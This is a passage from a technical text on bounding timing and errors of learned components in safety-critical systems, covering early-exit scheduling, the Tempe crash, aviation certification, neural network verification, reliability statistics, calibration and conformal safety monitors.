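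| Use of the two stages | Predicted confidence, A | Predicted confidence, B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on A | 0.975 | 0.40 | 1.375 |
| One on each | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.65 |
| Both on B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.75 |

A scheduler that always runs the image with the earliest deadline would run both stages on A, whereas Yao and colleagues' scheduler would run them on B. After each stage, their scheduler replaces the predicted confidence with the actual confidence, and it can move the remaining time to another image if confidence rose less than expected.

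Finding the best plan exactly can take too long when there are many images. Yao and colleagues therefore round the confidence values to coarser steps and record the least time needed to reach each total. They prove that, if the predictions are right and the steps are small enough, the result comes as close as desired to the best possible total. Smaller steps slow the calculation, so they chose steps of 0.1.

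They tested the system on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes of images, and ImageNet, which has 1,000. Deadlines ranged from 10 ms up to 300 ms for CIFAR-10 and 800 ms for ImageNet. They report 10% to 20% higher overall accuracy and almost no missed deadlines. Accuracy was usually within 2% of that of an ideal scheduler that knew every confidence value in advance. Scheduling took 0.5% to 6% of the total time.

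These results do not guarantee timing. The "worst-case" time of each stage was the upper end of a 99% confidence interval from 10,000 measurements, so a run could take longer. The researchers also counted a deadline as missed only if the first stage had not finished. Under very heavy load, all the schedulers they tested performed poorly. A safety-critical version would need true bounds for the mandatory stages and enough reserved time to run all of them, much like Stankovic and Ramamritham's error handler.

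It would also need evidence that the answer from the mandatory stage is good enough to act on. If engineers stop the early-exit network after 25 ms, every answer arrives on time, but the one input in ten that needs the full 40 ms gets an unfinished answer. Those are the difficult inputs, on which mistakes are more likely, so the predictable timing comes with more uncertainty about whether the answer is right.

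The confidence value isn't enough to settle that question, because it comes from the same network. If the first stage classifies a pedestrian as a shadow with a confidence of 0.95, the scheduler predicts that another stage will raise the confidence by only 0.025. It will probably give the time to another image, even if the remaining layers would have corrected the mistake.

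## Why the worth of a learned component's output cannot be known beforehand

A routine that sorts a list of numbers has a short and complete specification. Its output must contain exactly the input numbers, in ascending order. This specification determines the right output for every list, including lists nobody has tried, so an engineer can prove the routine correct before anyone runs it. A second program can also check each output at run time by comparing neighbouring numbers and confirming that each number occurs as often as it did in the input.

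Nobody can write such a specification for a pedestrian detector. "Report every pedestrian in the image" is clear enough in English, but the detector receives pixels, and nobody knows a rule for deciding which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. A program that applied such a rule would be a perfect detector, so engineers would have no reason to train a network. Instead, they collect images, pay people to mark the pedestrians, and adjust the network until its output mostly agrees with the marks.

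### Examples in place of a specification

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) quote the slogan "data is the new specification" in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. A dataset is a poor specification because it gives the right answer only for the images it contains. For any other image, the network's answer depends on how it happened to generalise from the training images.

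The people who label the images must also decide questions that the English requirement leaves open, such as whether someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. A wrong label, or a kind of scene missing from the collection, is then a fault in the requirement itself. Testing the network on more data collected in the same way is unlikely to reveal it.

Bensalem and colleagues divide a network's error rate into three parts. The estimation error arises because training did not find the best weights for the chosen design. The approximation error arises because even the best weights fall short of the best possible classifier. The Bayes error arises when the right answer is not fixed, for example because two people label the same image differently. Better training can't remove the Bayes error, but more careful data collection can reduce it.

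### What an average leaves out

The error rate that Bensalem and colleagues divide in this way is

*G* = Σ *e*(*x*) · *O*(*x*)

where *e*(*x*) is 1 if the network's answer to input *x* is wrong and 0 if it is right. *O*(*x*) is the probability that *x* occurs in operation, and engineers call the whole set of these probabilities the operational profile. *G* is therefore the probability that the network fails on a randomly chosen input.

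Suppose a detector has the following results.

| Conditions | Share of images | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 95% | 0.5% |
| Night | 5% | 10.5% |

The network's overall error rate is 1%, so its makers can truthfully advertise 99% accuracy. For a customer who drives only at night, the same network has an error rate of 10.5%.

Separate figures for day and night would help, but they would still be averages. For the next image, *e*(*x*) is either 0 or 1, and *G* does not determine which. The worst-case execution time is a maximum over all inputs, and the corresponding maximum of *e*(*x*) is 1 if the network gets even one possible input wrong. Bensalem and colleagues write that failures of machine-learning models are "too easy to find", so this maximum is 1 for practically every real network, which makes it a valid but useless worst-case bound.

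An average error rate also doesn't show how errors cluster. Suppose a detector processes ten images a second and gets 1% of them wrong. It might miss a pedestrian for a tenth of a second every ten seconds, which would hardly matter. It might instead miss the same pedestrian in every image for five seconds and then make no errors for the next eight minutes.

### Small changes and unfamiliar scenes

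A network may give the right answer for one image and a wrong one for an image that looks the same to a person. A simple detector can show why. Its input is a 32 × 32 colour image, made up of 3,072 values between 0 and 1. The detector multiplies each value by a weight of +0.05 or −0.05, adds up the results, and reports a pedestrian if the total is above zero. For a certain image, the total is 1.0.

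If every value with a positive weight falls by 0.01 and every value with a negative weight rises by 0.01, the total falls by 3,072 × 0.05 × 0.01, or about 1.5, and the detector no longer reports the pedestrian. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only about 0.03, so an engineer who tested the detector with random noise would conclude that it was stable. Real networks have many layers and are harder to analyse, but they too add up many small effects. An attacker can search for a harmful combination, and dirt on the lens or a shadow may occasionally produce something close to one.

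Other errors arise because the scene is unlike anything in the training data. A classifier that can choose only between vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist must label a horse in the road as one of them, and it may do so with high confidence. Designers can add a class for unknown objects, but the rest of the software then needs a safe way to handle an object it cannot identify.

Baruah, Burns and Griffin (2022), in *Functional Uncertainty in Real-Time Safety-Critical Systems*, write that conditions such as road markings, nearby vehicles, weather and light also affect how well a detector works on familiar objects. They think it unlikely that a single component can give an answer certain enough for safety-critical use, even when its input is familiar.

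### Repeatable answers can still be wrong

The same network can also give different answers to exactly the same image. Computers round the result of each floating-point addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps four digits might have to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000, it rounds 1,000.4 down to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8 and rounds that up to 1,001.

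A GPU divides a layer's sums among many arithmetic units, and with some software the order in which it combines the partial results varies from run to run. GPUs also often process images in batches to save time, and the software may divide the sums differently for eight images than for one, so the output for one image can depend on how many others arrived at the same time.

Networks commonly calculate with about seven digits, so the differences are usually tiny. They change a decision only when a score is very close to a threshold, for example if a detector reports objects that score at least 0.5 and an object scores 0.5000001 in one run and 0.4999999 in the next. Number formats with fewer digits make such changes more likely, and a program that tracks objects over time can carry the difference into later images.

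Engineers can remove this variation by fixing the order of the additions, the batch size, the software version and the hardware, though this usually slows the computation. Generated C programs that run on one core, like those described earlier, already add in a fixed order. Removing the variation makes the answers repeatable, but a detector that misses a pedestrian in an image will then miss that pedestrian every time it processes the same image.

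Discussions of certification often blur the distinction between randomness and unpredictability. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of a European standards group for AI in aviation, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, reply in effect that a trained model's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, because the model responds consistently to similar inputs. They are right that the outputs are not random, once engineers have fixed how the arithmetic is done. But they go too far in ruling out unpredictability, since two inputs that look alike can still get different answers, and a model can give the same wrong answer to similar inputs.

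Rueß (2022) writes in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* that current safety engineering covers only deterministic systems in well-defined operating contexts. A network with fixed weights and fixed arithmetic can be deterministic, but a public road is not a well-defined operating context.

### Why worth is harder to bound than time

Engineers measure how long a program takes in seconds, whatever the program does, so they can add the times of two steps and compare the total with a deadline.

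The worth of a learned component's output has no common scale. Suppose engineers define it as the share of obstacles that a detector finds, and the detector finds 19 out of 20 in each of two scenes. Both outputs are worth 0.95, but in one scene the detector missed a bin behind a fence and in the other it missed a child in the lane. Engineers could give dangerous obstacles more weight, but the danger also depends on the car's speed and path. They would also have to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed obstacle, since a car that brakes hard for nothing may cause a rear-end collision.

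A timer can detect a late answer, but a wrong one may go unnoticed because the car has no correct answer to compare it with. Indirect evidence, such as a disagreement between two sensors or between the answers for successive images, can sometimes show that something is wrong, but not what the right answer is. If the detector makes the same mistake in every image and no other sensor contradicts it, the car may have no sign of the error.

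### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself, with a human operator on board, when it killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct how its software had classified her. Such classifiers are normally learned components.

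| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
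| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected her early and tracked her until the crash, but it did not recognise that she was crossing the road. It normally predicted an object's path from its class and earlier positions, but whenever the class changed, it stopped using the earlier positions. It also treated "other" objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

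The system could brake at up to 7 m/s², and it could increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was roughly 48 m from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash and needed about 42 m to stop within those limits, so a correct prediction at that point would still have been in time. When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before the crash, about 22 m remained and the car would have needed at least 27 m.

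It then waited one second without braking. Uber had built in this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it gave her no warning. After the delay, it could no longer prevent the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (17 m/s).

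Even without the delay, a car braking under the same limits would have hit her at about 32 mph, by a rough calculation, because the braking force would have built up so slowly. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber later removed the delay and allowed the braking force to build up four times as fast. With both changes, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph.

The changing classifications were a failure of perception, which engineers have to expect from a component whose output nobody can guarantee. The decisions to discard the earlier positions, to delay braking and not to brake just to soften an impact were design failures. The loss of a second safety system was also a design failure. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted automatic emergency braking, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible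 because their radars shared frequencies and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

Uber relied on the operator as its main safeguard in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also criticised Uber for removing the second operator from its test cars, rarely checking what the remaining one was doing, and not adequately managing the risk from limitations it knew its software had.

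The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so a program that looked only for faults and late results would have found nothing wrong. But the repeated changes of class were a sign that the software could not identify something close to the car's path. A more cautious design could have slowed down for that reason alone, though it would also have slowed down for some harmless objects.

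Uber reran the sensor data with newer software that kept the earlier positions and included other changes. Uber reported that this version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is good evidence that Uber fixed the faults that caused this crash, but weak evidence about other unusual scenes, because Uber ran the simulation itself and used the recording that had exposed the faults.

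### Certifying a function without a full specification

Aviation authorities certify software against written requirements. Engineers specify what each function must do, trace the code to those requirements and test that it meets them. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that this process fails for a neural network, because nobody can link an individual weight to a requirement.

Coverage, a common measure of how thorough tests are, also loses its meaning for neural networks. In the earlier program that averages temperature readings, a test with only good readings never runs block D, which replaces bad ones. Engineers who record which blocks have run will see that D is untested. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

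EASA's guidance replaces part of this evidence with what it calls learning assurance. Developers must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component performs at a specified level and copes with new and slightly altered inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the main objectives:

- The data must suit the intended operating conditions, and developers must check its labels and completeness.
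- Developers must measure performance on independent data and put a number on how well it will carry over to new inputs.
- They must show that moving the network to the aircraft's computer does not degrade its behaviour.
- People must be able to understand the outputs to an appropriate extent.

These objectives match the causes of functional uncertainty quite closely, but they do not guarantee each output. EASA's restrictions reflect this. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. At first, EASA will accept no machine-learning component at level A or B. Any component it accepts during this period must learn from labelled examples and finish learning before it enters service. Developers also cannot claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

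The FAA has started with individual projects instead of general rules. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation, so engineers can presumably compare the two outputs. That makes the network a much easier case than a pedestrian detector, for which there is no conventional algorithm to compare against.

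A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing an industry standard for North America and Europe. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the draft, the first issue is limited to networks at level C and below that do not learn in operation. The committee describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Developers would therefore show that errors are rare enough for the function's level, whereas the designer of a sorting routine could show that there are none.

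The committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. EASA's detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act, are also still only proposed. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that public comments had closed in March and the agency had yet to respond to them. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA released wider draft guidance covering systems that operate with no human present.

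For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Bensalem and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the system's performance is limited or its specification is incomplete. A detector that works as built but misses a pedestrian falls under ISO 21448. In December 2024, ISO added ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement among experts than a full international standard.

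## Bounding a network's errors by proof and by statistics

Nobody can write a complete specification for a pedestrian detector, but engineers can specify small parts of its behaviour and try to prove that the network always meets those specifications. Where they can't prove enough, they can use test results to estimate an upper bound on how often the network is wrong.

### Proving a property for every input in a region

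To verify a network formally, engineers choose an input region and an output property. The region might contain every image whose pixel values are all within 0.01 of those in a given photograph, and the property might be that "pedestrian" gets the highest score. A verification tool then tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the region.

Testing cannot cover every input, even in a small region. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values. With 8-bit colour, each value can take about five levels within 0.01 of the original on a scale from 0 to 1, so the region contains about 5³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,000 digits.

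A tiny network shows how a proof works. Its inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ lie between 0 and 1, and its output is

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

where ReLU is the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the output controls a valve, and engineers need to prove that it never exceeds 1.2.

The simplest method, interval propagation, calculates the range of each part in turn. Both *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 1, and *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too high to prove the property. The true maximum is 1. Interval propagation overestimates it by adding the maxima of the two terms, which cannot occur together because the first requires *x*₂ to be 0 and the second requires it to be 1.

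A tighter method keeps track of how each part depends on the inputs. When *z* lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) never exceeds (*z* + 1)/2, the straight line that joins its values at the two ends. Replacing both ReLUs with this line gives

*y* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 = *x*₁ + 1/2

Now *x*₂ cancels out and the bound falls to 1.5. This is a linear relaxation, because it replaces a bent function with a straight line that is never below it.

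The tool can close the rest of the gap by branching, which means splitting the problem into cases according to whether each ReLU's input is positive or negative.

| Case | Output | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ ≤ *x*₂ | ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) | 1 |
| *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 1 | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 1 |
| *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ 1 | 2*x*₁ − 1 | 1 |

The output is at most 1 in every case, which proves the property. The tool could also cut the range of *x*₂ into *k* equal strips and use interval propagation on each. The bound is then 1 + 1/*k*, so five strips are enough to prove a limit of 1.2.

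Branching can take very long in a larger network because each ReLU whose input can be either positive or negative may double the number of cases. With 300 such ReLUs, there could be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Tools therefore calculate a bound for each case and divide the case further only if the bound is too high. Many also search for a counterexample, an input in the region that violates the property, before they attempt a proof. If a tool finds neither a proof nor a counterexample before its time runs out, it remains unknown whether the property holds.

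### What verification tools can solve

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how 13 tools performed on 3,373 problems in the main track. The networks ranged in size from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Time limits per problem ranged from 20 seconds for small sentence classifiers to an average of 20 minutes for the largest network.

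The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branching and runs mainly on a GPU. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94%. About a third of the problems involved the small sentence classifiers, which have around 4,000 parameters each. It solved all of those and 91% of the rest.

The winner solved 3,164 problems. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182, so a solved problem can mean that the network violates the property. Its results on some of the problem sets show that a network's number of parameters does not determine how hard a proof is.

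| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with weights of ±1 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |

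Bensalem and colleagues wrote in 2023 that formal verification was unlikely to scale to modern networks, which have millions or billions of parameters. The VGG-16 result suggests they were too pessimistic about size alone, although it covers only 18 properties of one network. Tools have also become much faster. Researchers originally needed seconds to days to check one property of the ACAS Xu networks, which advise pilots on which way to turn, and some checks never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

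A proof is useful only if the tool that produced it is correct. Even the winner gave one wrong result, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months, mostly by having an AI model write the code.

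The organisers cannot always tell whether a claimed proof is right. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. Nobody found a counterexample to any of them, but the designers of this set had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so an unsound tool could easily go unnoticed. ACT gave ten wrong results on other problems. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require each tool to output its proof so that a separate program can check it.

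Rounding is another reason a proof may not hold on the machine. Many tools model the network in exact arithmetic, but the real network rounds its results, so an output proved to be below a limit could be slightly above it on a real processor. Engineers can allow for this by proving a somewhat stricter limit than they need.

### What a proof covers

A proof covers only the property and the region that the engineers specified. In the CIFAR and transformer problems, the region is usually a small neighbourhood around one labelled photograph. A proof shows that the network's answer stays the same throughout that neighbourhood, but it doesn't cover other photographs, such as one of the same pedestrian taken from two metres to the left.

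The regions can be very small. One set of 100 problems concerns a robot's camera that moves or turns slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre or by 0.00025 degrees. The winner solved 99 of them, but the camera on a moving robot would leave such a region almost immediately.

Enlarging the region makes the proof harder and may force engineers to accept a less accurate network. Kaulen trained classifiers for the CIFAR-10 photographs to make them easier to verify. One network, trained for changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value, classified 84% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that its correct answers were stable under such changes for 66% of the images. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding figures were 57% and 35%.

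Engineers can try to describe a more meaningful region with a second network that generates images. In one set of problems, a generator draws a vehicle at a given distance, with four other numbers controlling the surroundings. Another network estimates the distance from the image. The region is a range of distances and surroundings instead of a range of pixel values. The winner solved 20 of these 21 problems. However, the proofs apply only to images that the generator can draw, and engineers would need separate evidence that real roads look like those images.

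Verification works best for components with a few inputs that have a clear physical meaning. The competition included controllers with two to six inputs, and for these the region covered the whole range of states in which the system was meant to operate. The winner solved all 12 problems, proving the property in six and finding counterexamples in the other six. A proof like this can be part of a safety argument for a controller, but a pedestrian detector needs evidence about images that nobody can describe in advance.

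### How many failure-free tests are enough

Engineers can also estimate a failure rate by testing. If a component fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When all *n* trials pass, the upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%. For large *n*, that value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

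After 3,000 trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a billion, they need about three billion trials without a failure. If one of those trials fails, the upper limit rises to about 4.7 in three billion, and they need about 1.7 billion more trials without a failure to bring it back down to one in a billion.

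The calculation depends on several assumptions, although it does not extrapolate along a fitted curve as statistical estimates of execution time do. The trials must be independent. A thousand cars recording ten images a second would collect three billion images in three and a half days, but images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical and count as far fewer trials. The trials must also resemble real operation, since a million daytime images provide no evidence about night driving. The component must stay the same, so each retraining strictly requires a new test. Finally, the testers must notice every failure, which is hard if the people who label the images make mistakes more often than the network is allowed to.

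Butler and Finelli used this kind of calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A typical limit for an aircraft's most critical functions is one failure in a billion hours. The three billion hours of testing would take one computer about 340,000 years, and even 1,000 computers in parallel would need 340 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers cannot establish such reliability by testing. They also rejected the shortcut of multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs, because engineers cannot show by experiment that the programs fail independently at such low rates.

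Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using probabilities that represent a person's degree of belief. Suppose an engineer initially considers every failure rate equally plausible, and the system then runs for *t* hours without failing. The chance that it will survive another *s* hours is

*t*/(*t* + *s*)

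After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 99% chance of surviving a ten-hour flight but only a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours. An engineer needs other evidence, such as the simplicity of the design or a proof, to justify more confidence.

For conventional software that evidence can be strong, because a small program with a full specification may contain no faults at all. A perception network will usually fail well before the end of a long test, so engineers estimate its error rate from the failures. If a detector makes 100 errors in 10,000 independent images, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 1.2%. Testing can therefore support a modest claim about a network's reliability, and another part of the system has to provide the rest of the reliability required.

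### Whether a network's confidence means anything

Engineers would like to treat a classifier's confidence as the probability that its answer is right. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often its answers are right. For example, about 90% of the answers with a confidence of 0.9 should be correct.

To check calibration, engineers group answers by confidence and compare the answers in each group with the true labels. Suppose a test of 1,000 images gives these results.

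| Average confidence | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 200 | 55% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 70% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 85% |

This network is overconfident in every group. The average gap between its confidence and accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the answers, is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.09, or 9 percentage points. Engineers call this average the expected calibration error.

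A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's internal scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. If two classes have scores of 4 and 1, the usual conversion gives the first class a probability of e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹), or 95%. Dividing both scores by 2 first reduces this to 82%. Engineers choose the constant that makes the probabilities best fit a set of held-out images. The correction changes the network's confidence but not its answers, because the same class still has the highest score.

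A network can be well calibrated overall and still be overconfident in some conditions. The earlier detector, which is 99% accurate overall, would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every answer a confidence of 0.99, but that confidence would be far too high at night. A correction fitted on ordinary images may also fail on images taken in snow or with another camera.

### Sets of answers with a guaranteed average

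Conformal prediction gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen average frequency, even if the network's confidence is inaccurate. *Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment* (Huang, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual version, often called split conformal prediction because engineers keep some labelled data separate from the training data.

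Engineers first give each of *n* held-out cases a score that measures how badly the network did. The score could be 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the right label. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one with rank

⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

where *α* is the share of misses they will accept. With 99 cases and *α* = 0.05, this is the 95th score. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label whose score would be no higher.

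Suppose the 95th score is 0.8. The set then includes every label to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.2. If the network gives "pedestrian" 0.55, "cyclist" 0.35 and "vehicle" 0.10, the set contains the first two, and the car would have to drive in a way that is safe for both.

If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the set contains the right label. This guarantee holds however good the network is, but a poor network will produce large sets of little use.

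The number of held-out cases limits how strict the guarantee can be. With 18 cases and *α* = 0.05, the formula requires a 19th score, which doesn't exist, so the set has to include every label. Engineers need at least 1/*α* − 1 cases, which is 19 for a miss rate of 5% and almost a billion for a miss rate of one in a billion. Conformal prediction therefore doesn't avoid the problem that Butler and Finelli described.

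The 95% is also an average over possible sets of held-out cases. With 99 held-out cases, the true coverage of a particular detector will be between about 91% and 98% nine times out of ten. With 9,999, it will normally be within half a percentage point of 95%.

### Average coverage and coverage for each input

Average coverage has the same weakness as an average error rate. It can be 95% overall but only 57% on night images, if there are few of them.

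Engineers would prefer a guarantee for each input. Huang and colleagues explain that this is generally impossible without strong assumptions about the data, unless the prediction set always contains every label. A dataset of detailed images usually includes any exact image at most once, so it contains almost no information about how often the network is wrong on that image.

Engineers can partly solve this problem by calculating separate thresholds for day and night, provided they have enough held-out cases of each and the car can detect which applies. They can also give more weight to held-out cases that resemble the new input. This may improve coverage for unusual inputs, but the guarantee still holds only on average.

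Huang and colleagues suggest another approach for a small model on a device that can pass hard inputs to a large model elsewhere. They treat the large model's probabilities as the truth and limit the average share of locally handled inputs whose prediction sets fall short by that standard. In tests on image classification and questions about telecommunications, the method met its target while sending far fewer inputs to the large model. This is a reasonable way to save computation, but the guarantee doesn't protect against the large model's own errors, such as being confidently wrong about a pedestrian.

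All these guarantees require the held-out and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning every order of the combined cases is equally likely, as in a shuffled pack of cards. Successive moments of one drive are not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before. Held-out images from summer are not exchangeable with new ones from winter either.

### Adjusting the threshold as conditions change

Adaptive conformal prediction replaces the fixed threshold with one that changes after each result. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, use a rule that Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021:

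*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − *e*ₜ)

Here *α* is the target miss rate, *α*ₜ is the value used at step *t*, and *e*ₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. A lower *α*ₜ produces a larger prediction set. With *α* = 0.1 and *γ* = 0.005, each miss lowers *α*ₜ by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005, so one miss offsets nine successes, which keeps the long-run miss rate near 10%.

The rule also limits misses over a finite number of steps. Once *α*ₜ falls below zero, the set includes every possible answer and cannot miss, so *α*ₜ never drops below −*γ*. Adding up all the changes over *T* steps then shows that the share of misses is at most

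*α* + (*α*₁ + *γ*)/(*Tγ*)

where *α*₁ is the starting value. With the same numbers and *α*₁ = 0.1, the limit is 20.5% after 200 steps and about 10.2% after 10,000. It holds for any data, however much conditions change.

However, the limit does not prevent misses from clustering. Starting from 0.1, the rule allows 23 misses in a row before *α*ₜ falls below zero. The method also needs the right answer soon after each prediction. A car that predicts its own position can measure where it is a moment later, but a pedestrian detector in traffic normally never receives the right label.

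### A monitor that predicts collisions

Lin and colleagues used the adaptive method in a monitor that warns of collisions. They argue that detecting unfamiliar inputs is not enough, because a system may still handle them safely. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, their neural controller stayed safe on average when they changed the pole's mass, even though its inputs were unlike those in its training.

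Their monitor therefore predicts danger directly. It uses the last five positions, speeds and headings of a simulated car to predict the next five. The safety margin is the shortest predicted distance to an obstacle minus a minimum safe distance. The monitor uses adaptive conformal prediction to estimate how much of an overestimate this margin might be, and raises an alarm if the margin is smaller than that amount. For example, it raises an alarm if the predicted margin is 12 cm and the estimated overestimate is 15 cm.

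In the first experiment, a neural network steered a small car through a square hallway 1.5 m wide, using 21 lidar rays. The minimum safe distance was 30 cm. The researchers then removed three or five of the rays, or added noise to all of them. In the second experiment, a network trained with one other car on a racetrack had to drive among as many as five. The researchers set *α* to 0.1 and repeated each evaluation ten times.

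They compared several monitors. One used the predicted margin without any allowance for error, and others used ordinary, robust or adaptive conformal prediction. The last monitor added incremental learning to the adaptive method by saving cases with large prediction errors and training additional predictors on them. Each cell in the table gives recall, the share of safety violations that the monitor warned about, followed by precision, the share of alarms that were right.

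| Monitor | Five rays missing | Strongest noise | Up to five other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for error | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 0.97 | 0.82 / 0.71 |
| Ordinary conformal | 0.56 / 0.85 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.67 |
| Robust conformal | 0.45 / 0.87 | 0.63 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.71 |
| Adaptive conformal | 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 0.97 / 0.54 |
| Adaptive with incremental learning | 0.94 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 0.59 |

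The adaptive method helped most with noise and extra cars, where it found nearly all the violations but also raised many more false alarms. With five rays missing, its recall was no better than the ordinary method's. Incremental learning raised recall from 0.56 to 0.94, and the average warning came 4.75 steps before the violation instead of 3.11, so better predictions mattered more here than a better threshold. Robust conformal prediction assumes that conditions change by no more than a stated amount, and the researchers estimate that the change exceeded this amount in all their settings.

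The adaptive method achieved its guaranteed coverage but had a recall of 0.56. Coverage is measured over all time steps, most of which are harmless, so a monitor can be right about 90% of steps and still miss almost half of the violations.

Lin and colleagues ran their experiments in simulation and assumed that the monitor had error-free data on the map, the car's state and the position of every obstacle. In a real car, learned components would have to supply much of that data. Incremental learning also needs examples of the new conditions before it can help, so it would not improve the warnings the first time a lidar ray failed.

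### What each method assumes and guarantees

| Method | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
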